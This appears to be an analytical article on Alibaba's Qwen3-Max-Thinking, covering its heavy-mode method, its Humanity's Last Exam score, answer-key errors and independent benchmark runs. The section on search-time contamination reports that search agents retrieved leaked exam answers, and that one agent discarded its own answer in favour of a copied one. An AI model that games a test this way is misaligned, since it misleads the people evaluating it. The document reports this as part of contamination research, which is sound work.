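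Alibaba also published no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure what it contributes. It could have run the same number of rounds without lessons, or with only the earlier final answers in the prompt. Some of the gain might come from the way heavy mode chooses its final answer rather than from the lessons, and only such a test could separate the two. Hariri and colleagues argue that a score of this kind describes a whole system, and that researchers should report the prompts, aggregation rule, budget, stopping rule and uncertainty alongside it, none of which Alibaba reported.

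### Related methods and what they achieved

Heavy mode combines ideas that researchers had been developing for several years. Self-consistency, Self-Refine and Reflexion all appeared in conference papers in 2023. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, Self-Refine has a model criticise and rewrite its own answer, and Reflexion adds a written memory of past failures. Later systems such as ExpeL and ReasoningBank, which *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists among its predecessors, save lessons from one task for use in another. As Alibaba describes it, Heavy mode uses lessons only within a single problem.

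The methods most similar to Qwen3-Max-Thinking's also alternate between making parallel attempts and condensing them in some form. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) repeatedly merges small groups of attempts into improved ones. *PaCoRe* (2026) shortens each round's attempts into compact messages for the next round. In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026), a model trained to use experience made several rounds of attempts, with lessons extracted after each. It averaged 36.5 on six benchmarks, compared with 30.3 when the same model answered unaided. That comparison doesn't show whether the method beats parallel sampling with the same amount of compute.

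In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues tested a similar method at Meta. The model writes several drafts, condenses them into a summary of limited length and starts the next round from that summary. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9 with one long chain of thought and 86.7 with this method. The comparison matched only the tokens on the path to the final answer, which determine the waiting time. It left out the discarded drafts, so the higher score took more computation. When the researchers matched total tokens instead, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method scored 90.6 and repeatedly refining a single answer scored 90.4, so the parallel drafts saved time but barely improved accuracy.

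The best independent evidence for heavy mode's approach comes from Wang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu. Their method, Recycling Search Experience, runs 32 attempts per round. After each round, the model extracts results that seem sound and approaches that failed. Software removes near-duplicates from these lessons and adds the rest to the next prompt. The researchers ran one round without lessons and three with them, for a total of 128 attempts, and compared this with a majority vote over 128 attempts. The scores below are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

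| Benchmark | Majority vote | With lessons | Gain | Alibaba's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 72.7 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.6 | 68.6 | +3.9 | +3.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 56.3 | 60.3 | +4.0 | +2.0 |

Gains of this size make Alibaba's figures believable. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, also did better with lessons, scoring 62.8 on 100 mathematics questions from HLE, compared with 58.6 with voting. But lessons lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on IMOAnswerBench, from 46.0 with voting to 42.3.

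By the researchers' own figures, all the rounds together also used roughly 60 percent more computation than 128 plain attempts would have, and about 39 percent of the method's computation went to extracting lessons. The lessons did make later attempts on two mathematics contests only about half as long as the first ones. Extra computation cannot explain the whole advantage, because the 30-billion-parameter model was already ahead of voting on all four mathematics tests after its first round with lessons, when it had used about three-quarters as much computation.

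An ablation showed that both kinds of lesson helped. On the 2025 HMMT, the model scored 69.0 without lessons, 83.3 with only positive results, 81.6 with only warnings about failures and 83.9 with both. Part of the improvement came from attempts no longer running out of space before reaching an answer, but lessons still helped on hard problems when the researchers counted only completed attempts.

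Other studies found that a model's review of its own work can be a poor use of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 6.3 points lower with Self-Refine than with voting, and 10.1 points lower with a version of Reflexion that always made the model try again. These results do not contradict Wang and colleagues, because both methods revise one answer at a time and the models were small and had no special reasoning training. But they do show why Alibaba needed a baseline that used the same number of tokens, since reflection can seem better than a single attempt merely because the model writes more.

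In Yang and colleagues' tests, the effect of self-revision varied by model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's mathematics score rose from 76.7 to 80.0 percent when it criticised and revised its answer. The score reached 86.7 percent when the model chose among three attempts, which cost nearly twice as much as revising. Qwen3-Next-80B scored slightly lower with either method than with a single attempt.

Some of this variation may come from how similar a model's errors are across attempts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) used a mathematical model to compare parallel attempts with a single attempt that thinks for as long as all of them combined. Parallel attempts did better when the correlation between errors was 0 or 0.2, but worse when it was 0.5 or 0.8. Heavy mode uses both approaches, so the best split between attempts and rounds probably depends on the problem. Alibaba did not say whether it used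 the same split for every benchmark.

### When bad lessons spread errors

A wrong lesson in heavy mode can do more harm than a wrong attempt in parallel sampling, because it can affect every attempt in the next round instead of a single vote. For example, if the first round produces the false lesson that an equation has no negative solutions, all four attempts in the second round might ignore negative numbers, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

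*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates two stages in how an error carries over between attempts. The error propagates when it influences a later attempt, and it reproduces when the model writes it into a new lesson based on that attempt. Discarding old lessons after each round may therefore not remove the error.

Wang and colleagues measured how much false lessons matter. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check the lessons from two mathematics contests, and it classified 81 percent as valid for one contest and 84 percent for the other. They then replaced valid lessons with false ones in varying proportions and ran one round on the February 2024 HMMT.

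| Lessons in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.4 |
| As the model wrote them | 71.9 |
| All valid | 73.8 |
| 20 percent false | 70.1 |
| 40 percent false | 63.5 |
| 60 percent false | 59.5 |

A few false lessons did little harm on average. When 40 percent were false, about three-fifths of the benefit over working without lessons was lost, but even a mostly false set was slightly better than none. In a harsher test, Madaan and colleagues passed on only incorrect drafts. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because o3-mini was worse at spotting the errors.

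Research on systems that carry lessons between tasks has found similar problems. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts without stored lessons. In 52 percent of them, a language-model judge traced the failure to a lesson the model had followed, and in 20 percent the lesson was wrong. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 its failed attempts so that it could discard bad strategies. Instead, the model turned patterns from the failures into new strategies, and two of the final five were versions of the same fictional rule. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in stored records also spread to later tasks.

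Heavy mode should limit this damage if it starts each problem afresh, because a false lesson would not carry over to the next problem. On programming tasks and in runs with tools, the model can also catch some errors by running code. On GPQA or HLE without tools, it has to rely on its own judgement. Alibaba published no figures on how accurate the model's lessons were or how often heavy mode turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

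### No public access to heavy mode

Alibaba appears never to have offered heavy mode to users. Its launch post says people could use the model and its adaptive tool use in Qwen Chat, and Alibaba Cloud's news article describes access similarly, but neither mentions a way to turn on heavy mode. The sample API request in the launch post has a setting for thinking but none for the number of attempts or rounds.

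A developer could build something similar by sending several requests, asking the model to extract lessons from the answers, and including those lessons in the next set of requests. But the developer would have to choose the instructions, the final selection rule, the number of rounds and N, and might not match Alibaba's scores. The answers would also take longer, because each round must wait for the previous one. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the 2024 HMMT, the multi-round method took about 20 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for 128 parallel attempts.

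## The score of 58.3 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools

The most widely reported result from Alibaba's launch was a score of 58.3 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in heavy mode with web search and code tools.

### How the exam works

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released HLE in January 2025, when the best models were scoring above 90 percent on popular older tests. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted in part by a $500,000 prize fund.

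*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how the organisers chose the questions. They first tested each one on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. They rejected a short-answer question if any model got it right, and used a slightly looser rule for multiple choice, where a model can guess. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions. The organisers also looked for questions that models could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

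Humanity's Last Exam currently has 2,500 questions. VentureBeat's launch report gives 3,000, which matches an early version. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, counts 2,158 text-only questions; the other 342 include an image. Mathematics makes up 45 percent of the text-only questions. About a quarter of them are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

For each question, a model gives an answer and a confidence level. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the reference answer, and the score is the share of answers it marks correct. The reasoning earns no credit, so a lucky guess or a copied answer counts as much as a full derivation. The confidence levels are used for a separate measure, calibration error, which is high when a model often gives wrong answers with high confidence.

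When companies test a model with tools, they supply their own search engines and set their own limits on how long it can search, so two scores "with tools" can come from quite different conditions.

### Where the points came from

Alibaba Cloud's launch post has enough figures to split the score into parts.

| Type of run | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run without tools | 30.2 | – |
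| Ordinary run with tools | 49.8 | +19.6 |
| Parallel sampling with tools | 55.8 | +6.0 |
| Heavy mode with tools | 58.3 | +2.5 |

Tools account for 70 percent of the 28.1-point rise, and Alibaba's multi-round method accounts for 9 percent, or about 2.5 points. The method's gain is nearly the same without tools, at 2.4 points over parallel sampling.

Parallel sampling, in which the model makes extra attempts at a question, added 6.0 points with tools and 3.9 without. The gain may be larger with tools because attempts that involve searching differ more from one another. Two attempts from memory tend to contain the same mistake, but two that search may open different pages, one of which may have the missing fact.

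Qwen3-Max-Thinking also gained much more from tools than its rivals did in Alibaba's table.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 49.8 | +19.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | +15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | +12.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 35.5 | 45.5 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | +8.3 |

Qwen trailed Gemini by 7.3 points and GPT-5.2 by 5.3 without tools, but led them by 4.0 and 4.3 with tools. A model that gets more questions wrong without tools has more answers for a search to correct, which may explain part of Qwen's larger gain. But Claude had almost the same score as Qwen without tools and gained 7.2 points less. Qwen may have been better at using tools, Alibaba may have given it a better search engine, or its search may have reached pages that the other companies had blocked.

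### A lead of 12 points or 4

Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Thinking by more than 12 points in heavy mode, but by only about 4 points when all three models make one ordinary attempt with tools. A 4-point lead, or 100 questions on this 2,500-question exam, is still too large to be luck in the choice of questions, because a score near 50 percent has a standard error of one point.

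Heavy mode is more fairly compared with rival systems that also use extra computation on each question. OpenAI reported 50.0 with tools for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, which would make Alibaba's lead 8.3 points. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 Heavy, an xAI system that runs several copies of its model in parallel, had reached 50.7 by August 2025. That score is for the text questions only, and xAI's figure for the full set was 44.4.

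These comparisons support the press reports of a record, including QbitAI's (量子位), if the record is limited to systems that make many attempts. The ordinary score of 49.8 was not a record. GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored slightly higher, and on 27 January, the day after Alibaba's launch, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and reported 50.2 with tools and without a heavy mode.

The size of Qwen's lead also depends on which questions each company used. Qwen3-Max-Thinking cannot read images, so on the full set it would have had to guess the answers to most of the 342 image questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba staff that included members of the Qwen Team, tested the model on the text questions alone and reported a score of 30.0, almost the same as the 30.2 in the launch table. To get 30.2 on the full set with no credit for image questions, the model would have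 needed about 35 on the text questions. Alibaba therefore very probably used only the text questions for the score without tools, and may well have done the same for the score with tools.

The rivals' scores seem to come from a different set of questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4 on the text-only test, but Alibaba's launch table lists 37.5, Google's own figure for the full exam. Gemini's 45.8 with tools also comes from Google. If leaving out the image questions raised that score by the same 3 points, Qwen's lead over Gemini in ordinary runs would shrink from 4 points to about 1.

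That adjustment is uncertain because the effect varies by model. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 with tools scored 51.8 on the text questions, 1.6 points more than on the full set, while the difference for Grok 4 Heavy was 6.3 points. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4 in the text-only test, below the 35.5 in Alibaba's launch table, though the text-only test ran it at high effort instead of the maximum. Heavy mode would stay clearly ahead of Gemini after any of these adjustments, but the lead in ordinary runs might disappear.

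### Errors in the answer key

HLE has an unusually high share of wrong reference answers, partly because the organisers kept questions that models appeared to get wrong. If the reference answer was itself wrong, a model that answered correctly appeared to fail, so the question passed the filter.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and the models can solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions the models could not solve and all 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5 percent to 21 percent, and human reviewers then have to find the mistakes in the hardest questions.

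The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully. The article reported on an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature. In July 2025, FutureHouse used human experts and its own AI tools to estimate that published research contradicted the answers to 29 percent (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

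HLE's organisers then ran their own checks. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4 percent of questions overall and on about 18 percent in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many experts have to object.

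Zhai and colleagues tried to check and repair the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's reviewers made the final decision. The reviewers accepted only 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged. Experts repaired another 1,143, and the remaining 689 stayed unresolved, often because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge. Not all the repairs affect scores, because some items had a fault only in the worked solution, which HLE does not grade.

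One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of the drafts would be accepted if both were the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on a chip can produce tiny rounding differences. In theory the share is exactly 1, so a model that did the mathematics correctly got no credit.

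The study compared the models on the text questions before and after the repairs, using the average of five runs.

| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Original calibration error | Corrected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 66 | 57 |
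| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 |

All five models gained between 8 and 12 points, so the errors had lowered every model's score. Qwen now trailed GPT-5.2 by 5.1 points instead of 3.4, and still trailed Gemini by about 10. The result is more convincing because Alibaba had an interest in the outcome and the corrections did not improve its model's position.

Most of the gain came from items whose question or answer the experts had changed, where Qwen's score rose from 14.2 to 48.5. The two sets of figures imply that these items make up about a quarter of the text questions.

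Qwen had the highest calibration error of the five models, before and after the repairs. It was more likely than the others to state high confidence in a wrong answer, which accuracy scores such as 58.3 do not measure. On questions this difficult, its stated confidence would be a poor guide to which answers need checking.

The study did not include corrected scores for runs with tools, so it is unclear how much the repairs would change the 58.3. The gain might be smaller than 8 points, because the tools may already have helped the model match the answer key on some of the faulty questions.

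### When a search finds the answers

A model with web access can find the exam online. Han and colleagues at Scale AI call this search-time contamination. Unlike contamination of the training data, it happens during the test, and a model that copies a wrong reference answer gets credit for it.

People have reposted copies of HLE on Hugging Face. Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, in May and June 2025. For about 3.4 percent of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the exam that included the answers. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then submitted a different one it found in the copy.

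The strongest of the three agents scored more than 20 points higher on the affected questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 percent. A loss of 15 points on 3.4 percent of the questions lowers the score on the whole exam by about half a point.

The exam may also have leaked through sites other than Hugging Face. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before HLE's release, scores fell, especially for the strongest agent. Some of the excluded pages may have contained exam questions or answers, but others may just have had useful information. Scores remained well above those without search, so the agents also found plenty of legitimate help.

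In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers, some of whom work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gave the agent 149 biology and medicine questions from HLE and inspected every page it opened. It scored 15.4 percent without search and 24.8 percent with it.

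The researchers distinguished three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include links that look like copies of a benchmark or an exam site, which happened for 72 of the 149 questions. In the next, the agent opens a page with the question but no answer. In the most serious, the page also has the answer. That happened for only three questions, or 2 percent, and the agent got all three right. The automatic detector missed about a sixth of such cases on another benchmark, so there may have been a few more.

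The paper puts the inflation on HLE at up to 4 percent, apparently the difference between the agent's overall score and its 20.8 percent on questions with no suspicious links. This comparison assumes that questions with and without suspicious links were equally hard, and many of the suspicious links led to no answer. The three confirmed leaks could have added at most 2 points, even if the agent would otherwise have got all three questions wrong.

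Both estimates are far below the 19.6 points that Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained from tools, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of that gain. But they could account for much of a 4-point lead over Gemini or GPT-5.2 if those models had less access to leaked pages. Han and colleagues also tested search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a link to Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews. Those agents used older models than the ones in Alibaba's table, and the companies' tools may have changed since.

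The rate of leakage also depends heavily on the search engine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 100 questions from a well-known medical exam and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 percent of them. An agent from StepFun had done so for 9 percent, possibly because its search engine favours Chinese pages, and another agent, which seems to search mainly curated sources, had done so for none. The leakage rate for one system is therefore only a rough guide to the rate for another.

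Heavy mode could make the problem worse, because more attempts mean more searches and more chances to find a leaked answer. If one attempt found an answer, the take-experience step could pass it to every attempt in the next round. Nobody has measured this in Alibaba's system, but it is another possible reason extra attempts added more points with tools than without.

A developer can reduce the risk by blocking known copies of the exam, and both studies recommend that developers also publish details such as their search logs or blocking rules. The notes to Alibaba's table are missing, so it is unconfirmed whether the company blocked these copies or removed the image questions.

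### How long the score stood

Alibaba's 58.3 stayed ahead of the major American developers' published scores for a little over five weeks. Anthropic narrowed the gap on 5 February 2026, reporting 53.1 with tools for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March, OpenAI reported 58.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, a lead of 0.4 points, or about ten questions. The standard version of GPT-5.4 scored 52.1, higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking's ordinary run.

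In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7 with tools, well above both, and 56.8 without them. Less than three months after Alibaba's launch, a rival model had nearly matched heavy mode's score without searching the web or running code, so leaked pages could not have helped it during the test.

By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 77.4 percent in a comparison of search engines that allowed the model up to 25 rounds of searching per question. If the reference answers are wrong about as often as the experts disagreed with them, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85 percent on the original exam.

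## Independent benchmark runs compared with Alibaba's figures

Two benchmarking companies tested Qwen3-Max-Thinking soon after its launch. Artificial Analysis published its results on 29 January 2026, and Vals AI on 4 February. One of Artificial Analysis's results closely matched Alibaba's figure, but the company placed the model well below the three American models overall. Vals found it strong in finance and weaker at coding than the model it replaced.

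### An index score of 40

Artificial Analysis gave the model 40 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests into one score. Version 4.0, in use at the time, weighted four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the company sends every model the same prompts without worked examples, and its software for agentic tests provides only a command line and web access. The model therefore ran without the search and memory tools built into Qwen Chat.

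The table compares the model with others that Artificial Analysis scored on the same version.

| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, xhigh effort | OpenAI | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | Anthropic | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | Google | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 42 |
| **Qwen3-Max-Thinking** | Alibaba | **40** |
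| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, November preview | Alibaba | 32 |

The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked...* gave GPT-5.2 a score of 50 when the index came out, one point lower than in the table. With either figure, the American models are within three points of one another, and Qwen is eight points below the lowest of them. Qwen had also gained eight points between its preview and its full release.

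Luck in a single run cannot explain a gap that large. Artificial Analysis estimates the index's margin of error at less than one point either way, based on running some models more than ten times, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

In Alibaba's table, Qwen beat DeepSeek V3.2 on 17 of 19 benchmarks and by an average of 5.7 points across all 19, but it trailed DeepSeek by two points on the index.

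Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Only five of the ten tests in the index have a counterpart in Alibaba's table: GPQA, HLE, IFBench, AA-LCR and Tau² Bench. The other five cover office work, factual recall, command-line tasks, scientific programming and research-level physics. Artificial Analysis had also just dropped two tests that appear in Alibaba's table, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, because the best models had largely mastered them.

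Artificial Analysis's result is better evidence about overall parity than an average of tests that Alibaba picked, because Artificial Analysis chose its tests before the model came out and has no model of its own to promote. Its index still depends on which tests it includes, and it had no mathematics contests, where Qwen did well.

Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3 Max Thinking*, a page from later in 2026, lists a lower score for the same model, an estimated 21 points. The company had replaced many of the tests with harder ones and removed IFBench, on which Qwen had one of its best results, so this score is not comparable with the earlier 40.

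### What changed after the preview

Artificial Analysis had also tested the November preview, so its figures show how much Alibaba improved the model in less than three months.

| Measure | Preview | January release |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 32 | 40 |
| HLE without tools | about 13% | 26% |
| IFBench | 54% | 71% |
| GDPval-AA rating | 958 | 1170 |
| Tokens generated for the index | 30 million | 86 million |

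The gain on IFBench was especially large, at 17 points, or about 50 of the test's 294 questions. The finished model narrowly beat Kimi K2.5 (70 percent) and GLM-4.7 (68 percent).

The January model also wrote almost three times as many tokens as the preview. Some of its improvement may therefore come from longer thinking, which costs the user more, and some from better training, but the published figures don't show how much came from each. Length alone does not determine the score. Kimi K2.5 scored seven points higher than Qwen with about as many tokens (89 million), while GLM-4.7 used 167 million and scored only two points higher than Qwen.

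### Office work

GDPval-AA tests whether a model can produce the kinds of files people make at work, including reports, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. It uses 220 tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals from 44 occupations. The model works in a loop, using a command line and a web browser, until it submits its files.

Artificial Analysis then showed another model, Gemini 3 Pro, two competing submissions for the same task and asked which was better, without revealing which models had made them. It turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of comparisons that model A will win against model B, with a tie counting as half a win:

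expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The January release was rated 212 points above the preview, which means it should win about 77 percent of comparisons between them. Two models with equal ratings would each be expected to win 50 percent.

Ratings change as new models join the comparison. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis also replaced the judge with a newer Gemini model and corrected the ratings for occasional software failures. Scores from different dates are therefore hard to compare. An archived copy of its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from 3 June 2026 has all the relevant models on one scale. The last column applies the formula to those ratings.

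| Model | Rating | Expected share of wins against Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, xhigh effort | 1467 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 1452 | 86% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 1285 | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 1197 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 1184 | 57% |
| **Qwen3-Max-Thinking** | **1136** | – |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 1038 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, November preview | 948 | 25% |

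Qwen and Gemini 3 Pro were 48 points apart. Each rating has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the gap is probably real, but a user might not notice it. GPT-5.2 and Claude were far ahead of both, so an office choosing a model to draft spreadsheets and presentations would have had a clear reason to prefer either of them.

The preview had a reasoning mode but rated 90 points below the September model, which had none, so extra thinking does not automatically improve this kind of work. The finished model rated 98 points above the September model.

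### Factual recall

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows and whether it admits what it does not know. According to VentureBeat, it has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero:

score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0. Qwen scored −34, which means it answered at most 33 percent of the questions correctly. It would have reached 33 percent only by answering every question and getting the other 67 percent wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43 percent correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 54 percent.

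Gemini had the best overall score at the time, 13, followed by Claude at 10. GPT-5.2 scored −4 at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Kimi K2.5 scored −11, DeepSeek V3.2 −23 and MiniMax-M2.1 −30, all better than Qwen.

Artificial Analysis also calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. Gemini's rate was 88 percent and Claude's was 58 percent. If Qwen's accuracy was 25 percent, for example, its rate was about 79 percent. Gemini offset its frequent guessing by answering many more questions correctly.

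The result fits what Alibaba's own staff found on HLE, where Qwen was the most overconfident of five models. Web search would probably help with many of these questions, but without it the model is likely to guess.

AA-Omniscience makes up an eighth of the index, split equally between accuracy and avoiding hallucination. Qwen scored −34 on the test, which can account for at most about two points of its eight-point gap to Gemini and three points of its nine-point gap to Claude, so most of each gap must come from the other nine tests.

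### Finance and coding at Vals AI

Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) provides the best independent evidence in the model's favour. Qwen came second to Kimi K2.5 on CorpFin, a test on long corporate credit agreements. Vals had tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on other benchmarks, and if it had also run them on CorpFin by then, Qwen beat all three.

The model also improved on Qwen3-Max by 10 percent on Finance Agent, which tests financial analysts' research tasks. Vals did not specify whether that meant percentage points or a relative gain. Either way, the two results are a clear advance on the first public version. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Preview* (2025) said that version's performance "did not live up to the hype", with no top-five result on any Vals benchmark.

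On coding, however, Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than Qwen3-Max in two benchmarks. It came 20th on SWE-bench Verified and 25th on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in programming, system administration and related work. Vals attributed the difference to the new reasoning mode but did not explain how thinking had made the results worse.

Vals also warned that the model could become expensive on long agentic tasks, because the input grows at every step and the price per token rises with input length. Providers can limit the cost by caching, which means storing processed text and charging less to reuse it. Vals found that caching worked less well with the new model than with its predecessor.

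The model was also slow. Vals lists an average response time of 6 minutes 11 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the September preview. The two averages may cover different sets of tests, but one would expect a model that writes out its reasoning to take longer.

### The same tests, run twice

Three of the benchmarks in Alibaba's table also have a published outside result for this exact model.

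| Benchmark | Alibaba's figure | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 70.9 | 71 (Artificial Analysis) |
| HLE without tools | 30.2 | 26 (Artificial Analysis) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 20th place (Vals AI) |

The two IFBench figures agree to within rounding. Code checks the answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's standards. Artificial Analysis asks each question five times to reduce the effect of luck, and uses the benchmark's lenient scoring mode, which ignores stray text such as an introductory line before the answer. Alibaba did not name its scoring mode, but a stricter one would probably have given a lower score. The agreement is good evidence that Alibaba reported its IFBench score fairly.

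On HLE, Artificial Analysis's score is about four points lower than Alibaba's. Its use of only the 2,158 text questions doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Zhai and colleagues, the Alibaba team that checked the exam for errors, also left out the questions with images and got 30.0 for the same model. The next table adds two of the model's rivals.

| Model | Alibaba's launch table | Zhai and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
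|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 30.0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 22 |

Artificial Analysis got the lowest score for all three models, so at least part of the difference probably comes from its procedure. Its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* explains that each model answers each question once and a language model grades the answer. In January, that grader was GPT-4o, whereas the exam's makers used o3-mini. A stricter grader could reject answers that another would accept as equivalent to the correct one.

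Chance cannot account for the whole drop in Qwen's score, because one run of a model at this level on 2,158 questions has a standard error of at most about 0.9 points. Sampling settings could also matter, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value.

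Qwen trails GPT-5.2 by a fairly stable margin across the three sets of figures, at 5.3, 3.4 and 5.4 points. The 3.4-point gap is for GPT-5.2 at high effort instead of xhigh. Alibaba's HLE score for Qwen may be somewhat high by outside standards, but its table accurately shows the gap between the two models. The outside run did not use tools, so it does not test Alibaba's tool-assisted scores of 49.8 and 58.3.

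Artificial Analysis ran only the telecommunications part of Tau² Bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer with problems such as a failed data connection. Alibaba's table gives one figure for "Tau² Bench" without listing the parts it covers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Alibaba's January figures used the original version of AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis' own test. Artificial Analysis later corrected the answers to 16 of the test's 100 questions and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. Qwen trailed the American models by 2.0 to 5.3 points on the original version, and errors on 16 questions could easily have changed the order.

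### Could the settings explain the coding result?

Vals AI's February note gave the model's rank on SWE-bench Verified but not its score. The rank can still be interpreted using the rivals' scores in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an archived leaderboard from September 2026. Most of these scores are lower than those in Alibaba's table.

| Model | Alibaba's table | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
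| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 76.4 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1 | 67.6 | −5.5 |

A Vals score of 75.3, the score in Alibaba's table, would have placed Qwen fourth among the models on that leaderboard that were available by early February. A drop of 5.5 points, the same as DeepSeek's, would have placed it about ninth. Its twentieth place therefore suggests a considerably larger drop, although the archived list may omit some models that Vals had tested by February, and Vals may have changed its testing software since then.

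The software that runs the coding agent is one possible cause of the difference. Vals uses mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line for finding and repairing the faulty code. Vals chose this simple program so that the results would depend on the model. A model trained to use a dedicated file editor, for example, might do worse without one. Alibaba did not describe the software behind its score.

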